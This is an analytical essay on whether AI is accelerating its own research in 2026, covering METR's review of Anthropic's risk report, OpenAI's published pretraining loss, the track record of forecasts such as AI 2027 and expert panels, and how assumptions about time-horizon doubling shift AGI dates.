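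The episode shows how late a public warning can come. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a possibility the public learned about in November.

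### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's best public evidence comes from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

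In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

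In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Under standard scaling laws, the decline in loss should slow, because each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

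This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out everything models learn in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. That difference is more than a year and a half of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Loss can also fall quickly while capabilities rise at a more ordinary rate. Since February, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as its trend, depending on how much of Fable 5.2's score comes from recalculation.

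The sample may also matter, because if OpenAI trained its newer models on more code that resembled its own, they would predict the sample better without improving as much at other things. Still, Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. Some of the benefit of a lower loss may therefore appear only in later models.

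The curve also doesn't show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model as two years of research paying off at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. On this account, human researchers did most of the work, and the steep fall will end when OpenAI has caught up. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks anyone who credits AI should rule it out first. The timing fits gw's explanation, and the loss data alone can't rule it out.

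### Whether the acceleration will last

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly. If AI has already made Anthropic's researchers something like ten times as productive, better models should raise that further. The rate at which ideas get harder to find has also increased, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. If progress stayed at that rate, it would be a sign that AI is speeding up research more and more. Anthropic adds that AI research rarely depends on great insights and mostly consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well.

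A sceptic would say that several one-off gains happened to arrive in the same year. Mythos brought a jump, OpenAI repaired its pretraining, and Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI, which it can do only once. Epoch AI later found that the reasoning models of 2024 had also brought a one-off jump, along with a steeper trend. As AI takes over the remaining engineering, researchers will spend more of their time waiting for experiments and choosing between them. Computing power and judgment would then limit the pace.

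METR's finding of no bottlenecks is the best evidence against that reading, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The public evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic, probably with a lot of help from AI. It is much weaker evidence that progress will keep getting faster, since it covers about a year at one company.

The scores of Anthropic's next models should rule out some possibilities. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI has been rising by 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before the acceleration. If progress returned to that earlier rate, scores would be 4.5 points below the current trend after about four months. Two recent models have to differ by roughly that much to be told apart on Epoch AI's index. Compounding would take longer to detect. If the pace rose steadily from 29 to 43 points a year during 2027, scores wouldn't be 4.5 points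 above a constant 29-point trend until September or October.

Scores can't show why the pace changed, so companies would also need to publish how much computing power each model took to train. If AI is finding better algorithms, the computing power needed to reach a given level should fall faster than it used to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also suggests looking at the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips. Prices alone would be ambiguous, because ordinary growth in demand raises them too.

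Anthropic could also repeat its test of research judgment on cases where the human had already chosen well. If Claude's win rate on those cases rose from 20% to near 50%, AI would be able to help with the part of research that coding agents leave to people. If the rate stayed low while models kept getting better at code, the sceptics' case would be stronger. An assessment like METR's at another company would help show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic.

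## How well forecasts have done, and why dates are harder

METR published its findings about Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

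A forecast that moves by a year in three months may be a good response to new evidence, or it may never have had much evidence behind it. Older forecasts help show which is more likely, because some can now be checked against what happened.

### Forecasts for the next few months

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. METR's older, slower trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because growth seemed to have sped up.

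By March 5, Cotra had withdrawn the forecast as much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and she no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly a working week in METR's November tests, which confirms that 24 hours was too low. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's release, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, so her new guess may be slightly too high.

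Her other forecasts came closer. She expected a record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Recalculation may explain three of those points, so she was off by two to five points, or about two to four months of progress. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. OpenAI had about $50 billion in November, and Anthropic already had around $65 billion in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The combined total will therefore probably be somewhat higher than she forecast.

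Cotra also listed five tasks, each of which she was about 80% sure AI wouldn't manage in 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI had managed this by September at the latest, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five things should expect to get about one wrong, so this miss alone doesn't show that she was overconfident.

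The year before, she had made nearly the opposite mistakes. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She expected revenue of $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. The survey's starting figure for revenue was probably too low, which may explain part of the error.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also saw 2025 fall short of a fast forecast. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very rapid progress fairly compelling, and thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that month, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. Two weeks later, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year. That was faster than the historical rate of every 210 days, but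 far slower than the fast forecast.

Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. The fast case was therefore only half a year too early, even though its forecast in hours was too high by a factor of 3.5. A steep exponential trend can close a large gap in level in a short time.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake in 2025. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI reports that they overestimated progress on benchmarks, but it doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result. Todd, by contrast, concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

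Much of the difference comes from which tests they count. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. FrontierMath was also the one benchmark on which Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too low. But Todd finds similar errors outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53% a year earlier.

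Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

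Over periods of up to a year, these forecasters were usually right that AI would improve, but their estimates of how much were often off by several months of progress. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so consistently expecting more or less progress would not have removed the errors. The main advantage of short-range forecasts was that the forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been. Cotra knew within seven weeks that her time-horizon forecast was too low.

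### Forecasts over several years

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In 2022 it asked for the probability that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and AI systems did it in July 2025. In a separate study on biological risks, experts thought AI would match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test by 2030 and superforecasters said 2034, but a model had already reached that level.

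The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 became outdated almost as quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% success until 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so their forecast of 3.4 hours for December implied a doubling about every seven months. They then allowed more than three years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 hours to eight. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, but as a group the experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50%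 horizons, GPT-6 Astra reached eight hours in September.

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The institute's experts were less sceptical a year later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that they saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one or give substantial help by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

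| Forecast | Made | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour horizon, in Greenblatt's fast case | early 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, institute's experts | spring 2026 | December 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| 80% horizon of eight hours, institute's experts | spring 2026 | 2030 | about September 2026 |
| Solution to a famous open problem, AI researchers | December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |

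The errors in the table grow from months to decades as the forecasts get longer, but the comparison is unfair to long-range forecasters. As of 2026, we can know that a forecast of 2054 was wrong only if the event has already happened. If researchers also predicted 2054 for something that will take until 2090, we can't see that error yet. So the record shows that some long-range forecasts were far too late, but not that most were.

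Most forecasters were also right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when one of them says "six months", it means six to 18 months.

### How AI 2027's checkpoints turned out

Unlike most long-range forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes many intermediate predictions that people can check. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes the following years a few months at a time, until AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they spread much of the probability over the 2030s. Several newspapers reported the scenario as a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI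 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict any specific year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that progress, combined across its measures, was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

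The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027, because the published curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Because of the error, this comparison was a fair test of the published curve but not of the underlying model.

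By August 2026 the overall grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise probably reflects faster progress, but the group had also dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. A political prediction failed more clearly, since China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

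Even 65% is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as fantasy. But AI 2027 is famous for what happens after AI automates coding, and none of the graded predictions reaches that point, so the result supports the earlier part of the scenario much more than the later part. Turning the grade into a date also takes further assumptions. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from full automation of coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

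### Opinion moved more than the measurements

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool that had caused an earthquake in his profession. Wiblin recalls that many others changed their minds just as quickly. GPT-5 had disappointed the public, although its scores were on trend. Then programmers spent December using Claude Opus 4.5 and found they could leave it to do whole projects.

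This hardly showed in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record score rose by about six points between October 2025 and February 2026. The trend predicted just under five, and the difference is well within the error of a single score. On METR's newer tasks, the longest time horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. That is a doubling time of 3.4 months, slightly longer than the 2.9 months METR had estimated in January for models released since 2024.

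Steady improvement can make a sudden difference to users, because one mistake can ruin a long project. Wiblin argues that this happened when the chance of failing at any one step fell far enough for delegation to save time. Karpathy had good reason to change how he worked, but anyone who already expected the trend to continue had much less reason to change their AGI forecast.

Professional forecasters also revised their dates, partly because they changed their models. Lifland's median for AI that beats top human experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The July change came partly from corrections to the group's timelines model and the November one from early results of a new model. That model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it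 assumed that AI would help less with research before then.

That assumption now looks wrong. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI is speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, the group's biggest revision of 2025 moved its dates in the wrong direction.

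### What the 2026 dates refer to

The dates that people gave in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, but they are answers to different questions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
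| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Institute's superforecasters, April to May | AGI as the institute defines it | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Institute's experts, April to May | AGI as the institute defines it | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it is first available.

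The experts gave only an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by around 2057. Headlines such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstate the panel's confidence.

Forecast dates can also depend heavily on the milestone, even when the forecasters are the same. The panel's experts expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030 and to meet the AGI definition in 2050, a gap of 20 years that is nearly as wide as the whole range in the table.

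Different milestones also explain a good part of the gap between the AI Futures Project and Erdil, a researcher who co-founded the startup Mechanize. In a November debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a very similar event a year sooner at 35% to 65%. They disagree, but by much less than "2027 against 2040" suggests.

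The answers from the institute's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive more than a decade earlier. Definitions can't explain this gap, because top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding in most respects. It has to beat the best people, rather than those at the 90th percentile. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered before METR's report. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

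Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the step from superhuman researcher to top-expert AI to be short. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that AI may be unable to get the data it needs outside AI research, however good it is at research. METR studied only research at an AI company, so its report has no bearing on this step, and someone who had always expected a long delay there could accept all its findings and keep the same date.

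Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, who differ mainly on how much one can infer about human-level AI from a high benchmark score. More accurate forecasts of scores wouldn't settle that argument. Even if experts agreed, much uncertainty would remain. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

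Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that people also use "timeline" to mean the time until AI has some large physical effect, until humans can no longer change course, or until AI visibly takes over. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### An earlier date, from the human brain

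In 2020 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to calculate a date for transformative AI. She had no trend in task length to extend, so she estimated how much computation training such a system would take and when someone could afford it.

She took her estimates partly from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems had performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave some weight to these and several estimates in between, then made assumptions about how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve. The resulting median was around 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

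Cotra's model badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, a halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of four, while a halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180.

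The model also assumed that the computation used in training determines what AI can do. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning have since weakened that link. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", although the AI Futures Project's own model still uses a version of it.

### How small changes move the date

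Extending METR's trend looks much simpler than estimating the work of evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose that transformative AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.4d

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 27 months, in spring 2028. With January's doubling time of 4.3 months, it would take 32 months, until autumn 2028, and with the original seven months, it would take 52, until the middle of 2030. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the wait.

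| Assumption | Months if doubling takes 3.6 | Months if it takes 4.3 | Months if it takes 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12-hour start, 50% success | 27 | 32 | 52 |
| True start was 5.3 hours | 31 | 37 | 60 |
| True start was 66 hours | 18 | 21 | 34 |
| 80% success | 35 | 42 | 68 |
| 99% success | 54 | 65 | 106 |
| Three years of work instead of one | 32 | 39 | 63 |

The second and third rows use the ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide, but at the fastest doubling time its ends move the date by only four months in one direction and nine in the other. The required reliability affects the date more. The 80% row assumes that an 80% horizon is a fifth as long as a 50% horizon. The 99% row assumes that success falls with task length as it did in the worked example for METR's method, and requiring 99% reliability doubles the wait. Across the whole table, the date ranges from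 August 2027 to the end of 2034.

All these figures assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 19 months. If each later one takes 10% longer instead, the horizon gets there after about 37 months. The two paths are only about three weeks apart after the first two doublings, which is far too little for METR to detect. Even a perfect forecast for the next half-year would therefore leave the date of reaching 2,000 hours uncertain by a year and a half.

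The trend could speed up or slow down. The feedback loop described in the previous section would shorten the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend, considers the opposite case, in which the growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. If that growth came from scaling up reinforcement learning, developers could probably continue the scaling for little more than another year. If AGI doesn't arrive before spending on computing power slows down, the remaining progress might take many years. On that view, AGI is likely to come either soon or much later, so a median date between the two describes neither case.

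Short trends can also change soon after someone extrapolates them. Wiblin calculated in July 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at 8,400% a year, which would take it past the output of the world economy in early 2028. He meant this as a warning against naive extrapolation. At that rate, revenue would have grown from $47 billion in May to more than $200 billion by September, but it reached only about $65 billion.

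### Whether 2,000 hours would be enough

The 2,000-hour threshold is a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, although no new measurement had shown that one year was the right figure. Partly because of this change, his median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

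AI may pass the threshold on some kinds of task without transforming anything. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt still put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research assignments was only about 2.2 hours in October. If it keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030.

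The AI Futures Project has largely given up on using time horizons to set its dates. The group isn't sure which horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. It now prefers to estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that this speed-up was 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that automated coding requires a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

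This measure has a clearer end point than time horizons do, but its starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04, from a METR experiment. From that starting point, the programmers' gain has to double 8.9 times, from 0.04 to 19, which moves the date to spring 2030.

### One outcome to learn from

Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, so they can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance. AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition, so someone who names the right year might simply be lucky. Checkpoints like AI 2027's help only if being right about revenue and benchmarks in 2026 makes someone more likely to be right about what comes after, which nobody has yet been able to test.

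Agreement between methods does not make up for the missing outcomes either. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-up all gave nearly the same date for automated coding, and he became somewhat more confident. The group admitted that it might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favoured its existing views. Despite this agreement, METR's report departed from the model's predictions within three months. The methods in the November update use much of the same new evidence, but their dates for a superhuman AI researcher still range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

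More data may not narrow the range either. When a reader asked whether another year would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If AI progress is slower than expected, the probability spreads over more of the following decades.

Tadepalli thinks people are now changing their dates too quickly, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". For example, Google DeepMind has nearly caught up with its rivals, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If AI's help with research were now decisive, Google should have fallen further behind, yet few people seem to have lengthened their timelines in response to its progress. Mowshowitz agrees that some people are overreacting, but thinks many are only catching up with evidence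 they should have taken seriously months ago.

Anthropic's well-known prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made the claim precise enough to check. The AI would have to carry on AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people could, and do nearly all the remote work of scientific research in most fields. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. If no such system exists by early 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong, but the miss alone won't show whether it was off by one year or twenty.
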